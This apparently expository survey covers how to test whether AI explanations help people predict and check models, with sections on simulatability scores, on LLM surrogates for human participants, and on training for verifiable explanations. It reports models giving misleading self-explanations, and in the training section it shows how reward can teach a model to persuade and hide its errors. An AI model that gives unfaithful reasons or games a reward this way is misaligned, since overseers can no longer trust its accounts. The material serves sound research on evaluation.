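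The line-graph experiment can test how far prediction and understanding differ, because participants also described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of outputs correctly with perfect heatmaps, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two described none. Nearly all of the 11 who didn't describe the right pattern must still have been responding to the peak or valley in some way, even if they couldn't put it into words. The graphs offered no other clue to the class, and someone who guessed would get at least 16 of 20 right only about six times in a thousand.

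The opposite mismatch also occurred. With 85% overlap, 9 of the 17 people who named the right pattern predicted fewer than 80% of outputs correctly. Some may have known the rule but applied it to the wrong part of the line because the heatmap was slightly off. Others may not have fully understood the rule, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. Written descriptions are therefore no more reliable than predictions as a measure of understanding, though they can show what a person would struggle to explain to a colleague.

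Habit is a bigger problem when conditions change. Suppose hospital staff learn to expect "pneumonia" for any scan from the referral hospital. As long as every such scan has the printed label, they will predict the network's outputs as well as someone who knows that it uses the label. If the hospital stops printing labels, the outputs will change, and only the person who knows about the label will expect the change. A forward test on ordinary scans won't reveal this difference, but a counterfactual test can if it includes scans with the label removed or copied onto a scan from the other site. The evaluator should choose edits for which the network's rule and people's likely habits lead to different predictions, and should not show the same kinds of edit during practice.

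How much understanding a test should demand depends on what people will do with it. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating understanding as a set of abilities, grouped under recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Predicting is one part of understanding, and an evaluator can test others separately, as the Ms. Pac-Man study did by asking people to name an agent's goal. The staff who work with the pneumonia network mainly need to predict its output, while the engineers who have to stop it from using the label need to intervene. A good test for the engineers is to cover the label and check whether the repaired network's output still changes.

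## Testing whether a language model's own explanations help predict it

A language model can give reasons for any answer, and those reasons usually imply something about its other answers. If the reason it gives for rejecting a loan application is that the applicant's income is too low, a reader would expect it to accept the same applicant with a higher income. An evaluator can change the income, ask again and see whether the reader was right.

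### The procedure, with one example

1. Ask the target model a question, and record its answer and self-explanation.
2. Alter the question.
3. Show a predictor (a person or another model) the original question, the answer and the altered question, and ask what the target model will answer.
4. Show the predictor the explanation as well, and ask again.
5. Put the altered question to the target model, and score both predictions against its actual answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

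Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give an example in which a sensible explanation leads to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it was following the principle of not taking active measures.

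The altered question swapped the men and the women. A predictor can't tell from the first answer alone whether the model prefers inaction or sparing women. The explanation points to inaction, so the predictor should expect the model to choose going straight again. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

An evaluator can also test explanations without a predictor by asking the target model to alter the question. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own answer, then checked whether the edit worked. Larger models succeeded much more often. The team concludes that evaluators should test whether such explanations are reliable instead of assuming they are.

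### Measuring the gain

Let A₀ be the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. The simulatability gain is A₁ − A₀. Mayne and colleagues divide this by the largest gain possible to get the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made predictions worse.

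Suppose one model's explanations raise accuracy from 60% to 70%, and another's raise it from 90% to 95%. The first gain is twice as large in percentage points, but it removes only 10 of every 40 errors, for an NSG of 0.25. The second removes 5 of every 10, for an NSG of 0.50. The largest possible gain in the second case was 10 points.

Normalising can change a ranking. In Mayne and colleagues' results, explanations from GPT-5 nano raised accuracy from 69.5% to 79.5%, and those from GPT-5 mini raised it from 72.4% to 81.8%. GPT-5 nano has the larger gain in percentage points, but GPT-5 mini has the higher NSG (0.34 against 0.33).

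The NSG becomes unstable when A₀ is high. An error of one percentage point in A₁ changes the NSG by 0.025 if A₀ is 60%, but by 0.20 if A₀ is 95%. An NSG of 1 may also be impossible, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Even a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 0.78, compared with the 0.36 that Mayne and colleagues measured.

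### People became more confident but hardly more accurate

Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) tested both people and models as predictors. It used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require some general knowledge, and made seven follow-up questions from each one. Three language models each wrote one follow-up, and the other four followed fixed rules: challenge an assumption, replace the key term, change a word such as "all" to "some", or add a relevant fact.

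In the test with people, 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 0.05. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance or to seeing the question twice, since the volunteers always answered first without the explanations. The volunteers' average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

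An explanation may not help predict a model's answers if its reasons support different predictions. In one item, GPT-4 answered no when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. Its explanation mentioned their different shapes and weights, but also that Oscars are awards and that the game might damage them. In the altered question, the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. The first reason suggests that GPT-4 would now answer yes, while the others suggest that it would still answer no.

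On questions that challenged an assumption in this way, people were right 36% of the time before seeing the explanation and 40% after, both worse than a coin toss. These questions were meant to reverse the answer every time, but the models reversed theirs only 53% of the time, which may have misled people who expected a reversal.

The models that acted as predictors seemed to benefit much more. Accuracy rose by about 31 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 points for the stronger GPT-4.1. However, people always had to choose an answer, while these models could decline to guess, which counted as wrong. In one condition, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% with explanations, but it also declined less often (8% instead of 23%). When it did guess, it was right 86% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its accuracy would have risen from 78%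 to 85%, about half the reported gain.

### A positive result with patient and employee records

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 target models on seven datasets. In six of them, the model had to predict something about a person from a record, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars.

For the six sets of records, the altered question was another record from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. This avoids impossible cases. When the team tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

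Five models made the predictions, and four were also among the 18 targets. The table shows accuracy averaged across the five predictors for six of the targets.

| Target model | Without explanation | With explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 |
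| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 |

Explanations from all 18 models helped predict their behavior, with NSGs from 0.11 to 0.37. The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but above a modest size, larger models did not consistently give better ones.

The subject mattered more. The average NSG was 0.43 for predicting diabetes and only 0.06 for the car dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions much worse (−0.30).

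Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the target model. The count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation, so it overstates how often explanations caused mistakes.

Some of the gain came from correcting the predictors' bias toward predicting that the answer would change. When the target model's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% with them. Telling predictors how often answers change might produce some of the same gain, and a control group given that information would show how much.

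### Explanations written by other models

A plausible explanation might help predict a model's behavior even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The average NSG for each family was between 0.30 and 0.36 with the models' own explanations and between 0.28 and 0.33 with the replacements. In all five families, it was higher with the models' own explanations, by 0.017 to 0.043.

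In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet listed low pay, a junior position, age and education. In an altered version of the record, the employee had more education and had been there longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors correctly predicted the target model's answer when they read its own explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other model's.

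Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacement explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it didn't require such knowledge, and the remaining tenth may not either. A model could use the same assumption, such as that short service makes people leave, both to answer the question and to write the explanation, without observing how it reached the answer. In another test, described below, a second model trained on records of the target model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the target did.

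### Explanations that supply missing facts

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD 2.0 dataset. The altered question was another question about the same passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted the models' answers. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of predictions that exactly matched the target model's answer.

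| Explanation | Gain in percentage points, across the three models |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text, rephrased by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

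Smoother wording did not help, and the models' justifications were less useful than the single most influential sentence from the passage. For Llama 3, one of the target models, that sentence raised accuracy by 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence.

These gains may have little to do with understanding the target model. In the formal description of the experiment, the predictor, GPT-5 mini, receives the passage, but the printed prompts contain only the questions, the answer and the explanation. If GPT-5 mini did not see the passage, a sentence from it could help by supplying facts. In one example, the altered question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The target model's reasoning included the observation that the passage did not mention this office, so GPT-5 mini could correctly predict that the model would give no answer.

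Reasoning from a different model also helped a great deal. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting its own answers and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other two models' answers. Hong and Roth therefore attribute most of the benefit to information about the task.

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may also be specific to this setting. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models' explanations to users were more useful than their reasoning. That reasoning averaged 722 words, compared with about 33 in the June study, so the relevant part may have been harder to find.

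### No gain on unexpected behaviour in conversations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested explanations on more realistic material, mostly real conversations between users and chatbots. An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, looked for unexpected behaviour in a target model's replies. It then edited the conversation to find the cause, and the target model replied 30 times to each version.

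For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed code that produces random numbers. The code had inputs named "max" and "min", although "max" was not the maximum. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

Predictors had to judge whether a given edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The edits that made no difference were also plausible, because the investigator had thought them worth testing.

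Karvonen and colleagues tried five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. They explained the behaviour of two target models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. Without special training, neither model's explanations helped any of the predictors. (The effects of training come later.)

Another example from the same project shows how a model's stated reasons can miss the cause of its choice. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and in its reasoning it mentioned that the programme had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the programme to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies.

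The failure may partly reflect the difficulty of the task. Karvonen and colleagues also gave predictors three tools that read a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, and none helped either.

### Why the results conflict

The way each team altered its questions probably explains much of the conflict. A patient record lists about ten features, and the altered version changes one or two of them, so an explanation that names the features that mattered is likely to cover the change. A long conversation has far more details to edit, and an explanation may not mention the one that matters.

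Karvonen and colleagues also selected for unexpected behaviour. When a model acts for the reasons people would expect, its explanation can be right even if it only repeats common sense. Selecting surprising behaviour removes many of these cases.

The distance between the new question and the original also matters. When Mayne and colleagues allowed records to differ in up to three or five features, the NSG for Qwen3-32B fell. Distant questions can depend on beliefs that aren't in the explanation. If a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, a predictor can't tell from this whether the model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. But distance can't explain the August result, because most edits in that study changed only one thing and explanations still didn't help.

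Stronger predictors usually gain less from explanations because they have fewer errors to correct. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised accuracy by about 5 points for the two strongest predictors and 11 to 12 points for the other three. The difference is smaller when measured as the share of errors eliminated, which was about a quarter for the two strongest predictors and a third for the others. But predictor strength can't fully explain how much explanations help, because Gemma 3 12B, a fairly weak predictor in the August study, gained nothing.

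The most plausible remaining reason for the different results is the kind of behaviour being predicted. An evaluator could test this by taking ordinary and unexpected behaviour from the same conversations, editing the conversations in the same way, and using the same predictors for both. If explanations helped predict only the ordinary behaviour, their success on patient records would be little evidence that they help in the cases where people most need an explanation.

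None of this explains why people gained only a little in the January study, where model predictors gained more on the same kinds of question. Developers can't infer from any of the results with models whether explanations help users.

### What a gain shows about faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues treat the NSG as a measure of faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. A positive NSG shows that the explanations contained information that the predictor lacked or had not used, but that information need not describe how the model reached its answers. It can be a fact from a missing passage, or a common-sense reason that another model would also have given.

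The comparison with other models' explanations is better evidence of self-knowledge, because it removes most of the benefit that any competent writer's explanation could provide. In that comparison, the part of the NSG that might reflect self-knowledge is about 0.02 to 0.04.

Explanations that help on average can also mislead in the cases that matter most to an auditor. On income predictions, highly misleading explanations were about as common when race, sex or age changed as when they did not, which gave no sign that models systematically concealed the influence of these features. But in one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction when a person's race and marital status changed, although its explanation had mentioned neither. Mayne and colleagues also note that the models had no clear incentive to mislead in these tests, and that nobody knows whether the results apply to a model that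 is trying to hide its reasons.

An NSG of zero also doesn't prove that explanations are unfaithful. They may be accurate but give the predictor no new information, or they may concern a part of the question that the evaluator did not change. In another car dilemma, GPT-5.2 said that both outcomes were equally bad and that it had chosen one arbitrarily. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it could not help anyone predict the next choice.

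## Using AI models in place of human participants

The sample-size calculation earlier called for 540 people to compare one explanation with a control and a baseline. Comparing six explanations on four classifiers at that scale would take nearly 6,000, and few hospitals can spare even a dozen radiologists. A surrogate participant, an AI model that takes a person's place in the study, can work through the same material in hours at little cost. It doesn't remember the last study, and other researchers can rerun the experiment with the same prompts. Several experiments already described used surrogates, including Guo and colleagues' simulated auditor, the investigating agent in AuditBench and most of the raters in Zhu and colleagues' work. (A model that will read the explanations in actual use, such as an automated monitor, is not a surrogate. Testing it means testing the intended user.)

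Depending on the study's question, an AI model that stands in for people must rank explanation methods as they would, show how much the explanations would improve their performance, or, in a study of overreliance, accept the same wrong diagnoses they do.

### Training an agent on what participants would see

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, do not try to imitate people. Their "simulated evaluation" trains a small neural network, the agent, to do the participants' task:

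1. Collect cases that contain exactly what a participant would see, such as a person's details and LIME's weights, together with the right answer to the study's question.
2. Train one agent for each kind of explanation, and another without explanations.
3. Test each agent on new cases.

An agent's test accuracy indicates how much its explanation reveals about the answer. It is a practical estimate of what an ideal user could achieve, though the estimate is limited by how well the agent learns.

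Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. The forward simulation task was to predict an income classifier's outputs, and the human results came from Hase and Bansal's study. For counterfactual reasoning, online workers saw a piece of furniture and a model's price for it, then said whether the model would price a longer piece higher. In the third task, workers judged whether a model's training data had a particular bug, in which the average age of 38 had replaced the real ages of some high earners. The last two tasks had 20 workers per condition, who each answered 15 practice and 15 test questions. One of the explanations came from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves show how each feature affects its output.

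| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
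| | None (outputs only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents in the first two tasks had 16 training examples, about as many as the people had. In the third task, each question came with 1,000 explained cases, which people saw as scatter plots.

LIME suits the furniture task because its weight for length estimates how the price would change if this item were slightly longer. SHAP's share for length measures how far the item's length moved the price from the average, and it can be positive even if a longer item would be cheaper.

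When the agent did much better with one explanation than with the others, that explanation also helped people. Smaller differences in the agent's results did not reliably appear among people. With the data bug, LIME raised the agent's accuracy by almost nine points, but the seven-point difference among people was not significant. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences, and they intend the method to inform studies with people, not to replace them.

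The match on forward simulation is weaker evidence than it looks. Hase and Bansal hid the explanations during their forward test, while the agent received one with every test case. The agent's LIME explanations also included the prediction LIME's simplified model made for the case, an estimate of the output the agent had to predict. With only LIME's weights, the agent did slightly worse than with Anchor until it had 1,000 training examples.

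### Why an agent can use what people cannot

An agent can pick up any regularity that predicts the answer, even one that would mean nothing to a person. Suppose a software fault shifts a heatmap one pixel to the left whenever the diagnosis is wrong. An agent with enough training examples would discover the shift and catch every error, but a radiologist would see an ordinary heatmap. Real explanations can contain similar clues in the third decimal place of a weight, or in a pattern spread over hundreds of cases. With SHAP, the agent found the data bug every time, while people found it about two-thirds of the time.

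A high score therefore shows only that the information is in the explanation. A low score is more informative, because if a well-trained agent can't find the answer in an explanation, people can do so only with knowledge the agent lacks. On the furniture task, people had no such knowledge to draw on because they were told to ignore what they knew about prices. But a radiologist has years of knowledge that a small agent lacks, so an agent's failure on chest X-rays would be a poor reason to discard a heatmap.

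### Replaying human studies with language models

Language models already have general knowledge and can follow a study's instructions, so an evaluator can give them the participants' materials without training them first. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated one study of explanations with seven models. The two best models reached six of the study's nine statistical conclusions. Models did best when predicting an AI's output from what they had learned from the explanations, and worst when reporting how confident they were.

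Kenny and colleagues reran five studies with 14 models. For each model, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the conditions in the same order as people did, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Task in the original study | Conditions compared | Average rank correlation (95% interval) | Models whose own interval was above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
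| Rate interest in a recommended film | Six, including no explanation | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.77) | 13 of 14 |
| Learn to predict blood alcohol | Counterfactual, causal, none | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.82) | 11 of 14 |
| Judge whether someone earns over $50,000 | AI with similar examples, AI with feature attributions, no AI | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.80) | 8 of 14 |
| Improve a diabetes classifier by editing its data | Three dashboards | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.64) | 5 of 14 |
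| Rate willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal | Plans of different cost | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) | 14 of 14 |

These correlations are encouraging, but three of the studies had only three conditions. With three conditions, a correlation of 0.5 means that two neighbouring conditions are swapped, possibly the best two. A random order also gives a positive correlation half the time. On the income task, all 14 models had positive correlations, but only four reproduced the full order. The 14 models are also not independent tests, since they learned from much of the same text.

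The intervals also do not account for uncertainty in the human ranking. In the blood-alcohol study, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with neither, so a repeat with new people might produce a different order. The loan result shows that the models, like people, were less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes, but it does not compare rankings.

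Agreement was least certain for the diabetes classifier, where Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet both had correlations of −0.5. When Kenny and colleagues had a language model review 420 of the responses, 21% contradicted numbers in the prompt. The test set had only 116 patients, and almost half of the improvements in the reviewed responses amounted to one more patient classified correctly.

The models were also poor surrogates on a task not shown in the table, inferring people's professions from short biographies. They were so accurate without help that explanations had little to add. Kenny and colleagues moved this task to an appendix for that reason, so the published average may overstate how well the models stand in for people. On the income task, the control condition had no AI advice, so the comparison mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice. None of the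 five replays therefore tests whether surrogates can show how much an explanation adds to an AI's answer, which most verification studies need to measure.

The correlation also varied by model, from 0.88 for GPT-5 mini to 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B, averaged over the five studies. Newer models were not consistently better.

### When a wrong score still gives the right order

Two thermometers that both read five degrees too high will still show which room is warmer. Kenny and colleagues use a similar analogy to explain how a surrogate can rank explanations correctly despite getting every score wrong. Let μ_H(i) be people's average score with explanation i, and ε(i) the surrogate's error, so that its own average is μ_H(i) + ε(i). If people do better with explanation i than with j, the surrogate is certain to agree when

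|ε(i) − ε(j)| < μ_H(i) − μ_H(j)

In words, the difference between the surrogate's two errors must be smaller than the human gap. Suppose radiologists are right 70% of the time with heatmaps and 64% with similar examples, a gap of six points:

| Surrogate's error with heatmaps | Error with similar examples | Surrogate's scores | Difference in errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +15 | +18 | 85% and 82% | 3 | Right order, gap halved |
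| +15 | +24 | 85% and 88% | 9 | Wrong order |
| +24 | +15 | 94% and 79% | 9 | Right order, gap 2.5 times too large |

Meeting the condition guarantees the right order, but the order can also be right when the condition isn't met. The last row is an example, because its errors happen to exaggerate the real gap.

An evaluator can't check the condition without human results, but can use it to see which comparisons are risky. Two versions of the same heatmap method will probably cause similar errors, but the human gap between them may be tiny. The human gap between a heatmap and a written explanation may be larger, but a language model may also read text much better than images, which would make its errors differ too. Across 26 pairs of conditions, Kenny and colleagues found that more models agreed with the human order when the human gap was larger (a rank correlation of 0.54). Fourteen of those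 pairs came from the film study, so this is a tendency in a small set of studies, and evaluators can't use it to set a safe minimum gap.

### Why effect sizes and errors are harder

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of news headlines, with or without an AI's credibility label. The label shifted people's ratings and those of every model. It accounted for about 0.3% of the variation that other factors left unexplained in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 16.8% in Llama 3.2 3B's.

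Surrogates may also show effects that people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. This is a serious problem for research on explanations, where many careful trials have found no clear benefit, because a surrogate that nearly always shows a benefit would give the wrong result for those trials.

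People's mistakes are harder still to reproduce. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users play customers of the same AI service agent. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave more of their information at the start, complained less when the agent made a mistake and rated the service more highly. More capable models did not reliably behave more like people. Simulated users who rarely object are a poor guide to when real users would reject an AI's answer. In Zhu and colleagues' study, too, models and students agreed little more than they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated.

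### A procedure for using surrogates

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two sound uses of simulated participants. Researchers can use them to choose what to test on people, or combine their answers with human data and correct for their errors. An evaluator of explanations can do both:

1. Give the surrogate the task without explanations, and compare its accuracy with that of a few intended users. If it is nearly perfect, or far better than they are, choose harder cases or another model.
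2. Test all the candidate explanations, a no-explanation baseline and a control explanation, using models from more than one family. If a model gains as much from the control as from a real explanation, the content isn't responsible for the gain.
3. Discard candidates that are far behind with every model, and keep the close ones. Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with about 100 responses per condition. That was enough to recover 93% of each model's own pairwise orderings, which says nothing about whether people would agree.
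4. Test the remaining candidates on a sample of intended users, together with one that the surrogates rejected. If people do well with the rejected one, the screening can't be trusted.
5. Use the human sample to correct the surrogate's scores, and base the final claim on people. If the sample helped to choose the winner, recruit new people for the final trial, because the winner of a small study has usually been lucky.

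One method of correction is prediction-powered inference. The surrogate answers the same cases as the people, plus a much larger set that only it sees. The corrected estimate is

human average − λ × (surrogate's average on the shared cases − its average on the larger set)

Suppose radiologists with heatmaps are right on 66% of 200 scans. The surrogate is right on 80% of those scans but 77% of 5,000 others, which suggests that the 200 were slightly easier than usual. If λ is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 66 − 0.5 × (80 − 77) = 64.5%. If the surrogate generally overestimates radiologists' accuracy, that error cancels because it raises both of the surrogate's averages. The evaluator repeats the calculation for the baseline and subtracts the result. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ is close to 0 when the surrogate's answers are poor predictors of people's.

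Both sets of cases must come from the same population, and the AI model must not have been trained on the human answers. The human participants must also be the intended users, since students' answers can't be used to correct a model standing in for radiologists.

Simulated decisions have so far only slightly reduced the number of human participants needed. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 more human decisions, a gain of about 13%. With the same gain, the study that needed 540 people would still need about 480.

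Replacing human participants entirely with an AI model is riskier than the model's accuracy suggests. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This problem arises when the model's errors are correlated with the variable under study. If a model's responses are slightly too favorable whenever an explanation is present, any explanation will appear to help. Adding more simulated participants will only make this false result look more certain.

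### When surrogates know more than the users

Surrogates are least reliable when they have knowledge that the intended users lack. This can make an explanation seem less useful or more useful than it is. Suppose patients are to use an explanation to check a diagnosis. A model that can already make the diagnosis will do no better with the explanation, so the evaluator may discard one that patients need. If the explanation is a list of SHAP values, the same model may use it well, and the evaluator may keep an explanation that patients can't understand.

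Telling the model to act like a novice doesn't solve this. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026, *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*) studied simulated schoolchildren that teachers practise on. Each simulated child had instructions to keep certain misunderstandings, for example about subtraction. The team examined 130 conversations in which the child broke character at least once. In 67% of the lapses in the subtraction exercise, the child showed knowledge or used methods it should not have had.

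The team then returned to moments where the simulated child had shown too much ability. In the subtraction exercise, the original model, GPT-5.3-chat, broke character again in 62% of trials when given only the teacher's last question, and in 90% when its instructions included the earlier conversation. These rates don't measure how often lapses occur in general, because the team chose moments that had already gone wrong, but they suggest that testing with single questions can miss the problem. More capable models generally lapsed less, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) proposes building limits on knowledge into the simulator instead of relying on a prompt.

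A weaker model may match patients' average accuracy but fail on different cases, so it is not an easy substitute for them. The evaluator can check this by comparing which wrong diagnoses the patients and the model accept. If the two sets overlap no more than they would by chance, the evaluator can't use the model to learn which errors an explanation would help patients catch, and needs people even for the first round of screening.

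## Training models to give more useful explanations

A model trained to raise a score learns whatever raises it, including tricks the score was never meant to reward. A test that works well on ordinary explanations can therefore fail on explanations from a model trained to do well on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The developer has to choose the reward carefully, then check the result with a method that was not used in training.

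### Rewarding agreement or correct verdicts

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and can explain its answers in one of two styles. In the confident style, the model argues for its answer whether or not the answer is right. In the candid style, it shows each step and marks the doubtful ones. In this invented example, readers given confident explanations accept 99% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. With candid explanations, they accept 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

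| Reward | Model's right answers | Confident style earns | Candid style earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per accepted answer | 900 of 1,000 | 981 | 885 |
| 1 point per correct verdict | 900 of 1,000 | 901 | 925 |
| 1 point per correct verdict | 980 of 1,000 | 972 | 945 |
| 1 point per correct verdict | 500 of 1,000 | 545 | 825 |

Rewarding a model whenever its answer is accepted teaches it to persuade. Rewarding correct verdicts, meaning right answers accepted and wrong ones rejected, favours the candid style, but only if the model is wrong often enough. Once the model answers more than about 94% of the questions correctly, the confident style earns more reward, because it gains more by getting right answers accepted than it loses by hiding the few errors. The developer can prevent this by adding wrong answers to the training set or by giving them more weight, as the balanced verifiability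 score does.

Rewarding a model when readers judge its answers correctly is still risky if training can change the answers as well as the explanations. A wrong answer that readers reject gets the same reward as a right answer that they accept, so the reward doesn't favor right answers. The developer must either reward correct answers too or keep the answers fixed and train only the explanations.

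### More accurate models are not always easier to check

Most models get no such reward. Zhu and colleagues followed two openly available models through ordinary training to see how it affects verifiability. Each model first learned to predict text, then imitated good example answers, then learned from pairs of answers in which one was preferred, and then went through a final stage. Three AI raters judged the answers. The table shows results for one model, Tulu 3.1, on school mathematics problems. The last two columns average the easy and hard cells of the balanced score.

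| Stage | Model's accuracy | Balanced score | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 32% | 0.74 | 80% | 67% |
| Imitation | 66% | 0.85 | 79% | 91% |
| Preferences | 82% | 0.82 | 71% | 93% |
| Final model | 88% | 0.84 | 74% | 94% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that verifiability stagnated while accuracy rose. This conclusion fits the later stages better than the whole process, because the balanced score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 from the first stage to the last for both models on all four question sets. Nearly all of that gain came from right answers.

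The preference stage had the most consistent effect, which was to make raters accept more answers, both right and wrong. In all eight combinations of model and question set, their accuracy fell by 2 to 8 percentage points on wrong answers and rose by 1 to 12 on right ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this stage makes every justification more fluent and so removes clues to the errors.

Another possible reason is that as a model improves, its remaining mistakes are on harder problems, which raters also find harder to judge. Comparing justifications only for questions the model got wrong at both stages would help separate the two possible reasons.

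The same problem affects their comparison of seven models. On the school problems, the three least accurate models had balanced scores of 0.76 to 0.80, and the four most accurate had scores of 0.57 to 0.65. The gap was mostly on wrong answers, but the accurate models made only about 4 to 15 mistakes each in 200 questions, so those scores are very uncertain. Accuracy also doesn't always come with low verifiability. On competition mathematics, Llama 4 Maverick answered 90% of the questions correctly and had the highest balanced score of all seven, 0.83.

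### Rewording a justification or adding information to it

Zhu and colleagues also tried rewriting justifications after the model had answered, without changing the answers. They tested three changes of style (numbered steps, formal wording and shorter text), then two methods that add information.

In the first, "reflect-and-rephrase", a model compares a justification with other sampled answers to the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the justification to mark the doubtful steps. This requires several answers per question but no answer key. The second, "oracle-rephrase", splits the justification into separate claims, has a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) check each one, and inserts a visible note after any claim the checker found false or could not verify.

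The table shows the range of changes in the balanced score for justifications from three small models.

| Method | School maths | Competition maths | General knowledge (MMLU) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of style | −0.08 to −0.02 | −0.02 to +0.03 | 0.00 to +0.04 | −0.01 to +0.03 |
| Cross-checking with other answers | +0.03 to +0.08 | +0.02 to +0.06 | 0.00 to +0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 |
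| Outside fact-checks | not tested | not tested | +0.05 to +0.09 | +0.03 to +0.07 |

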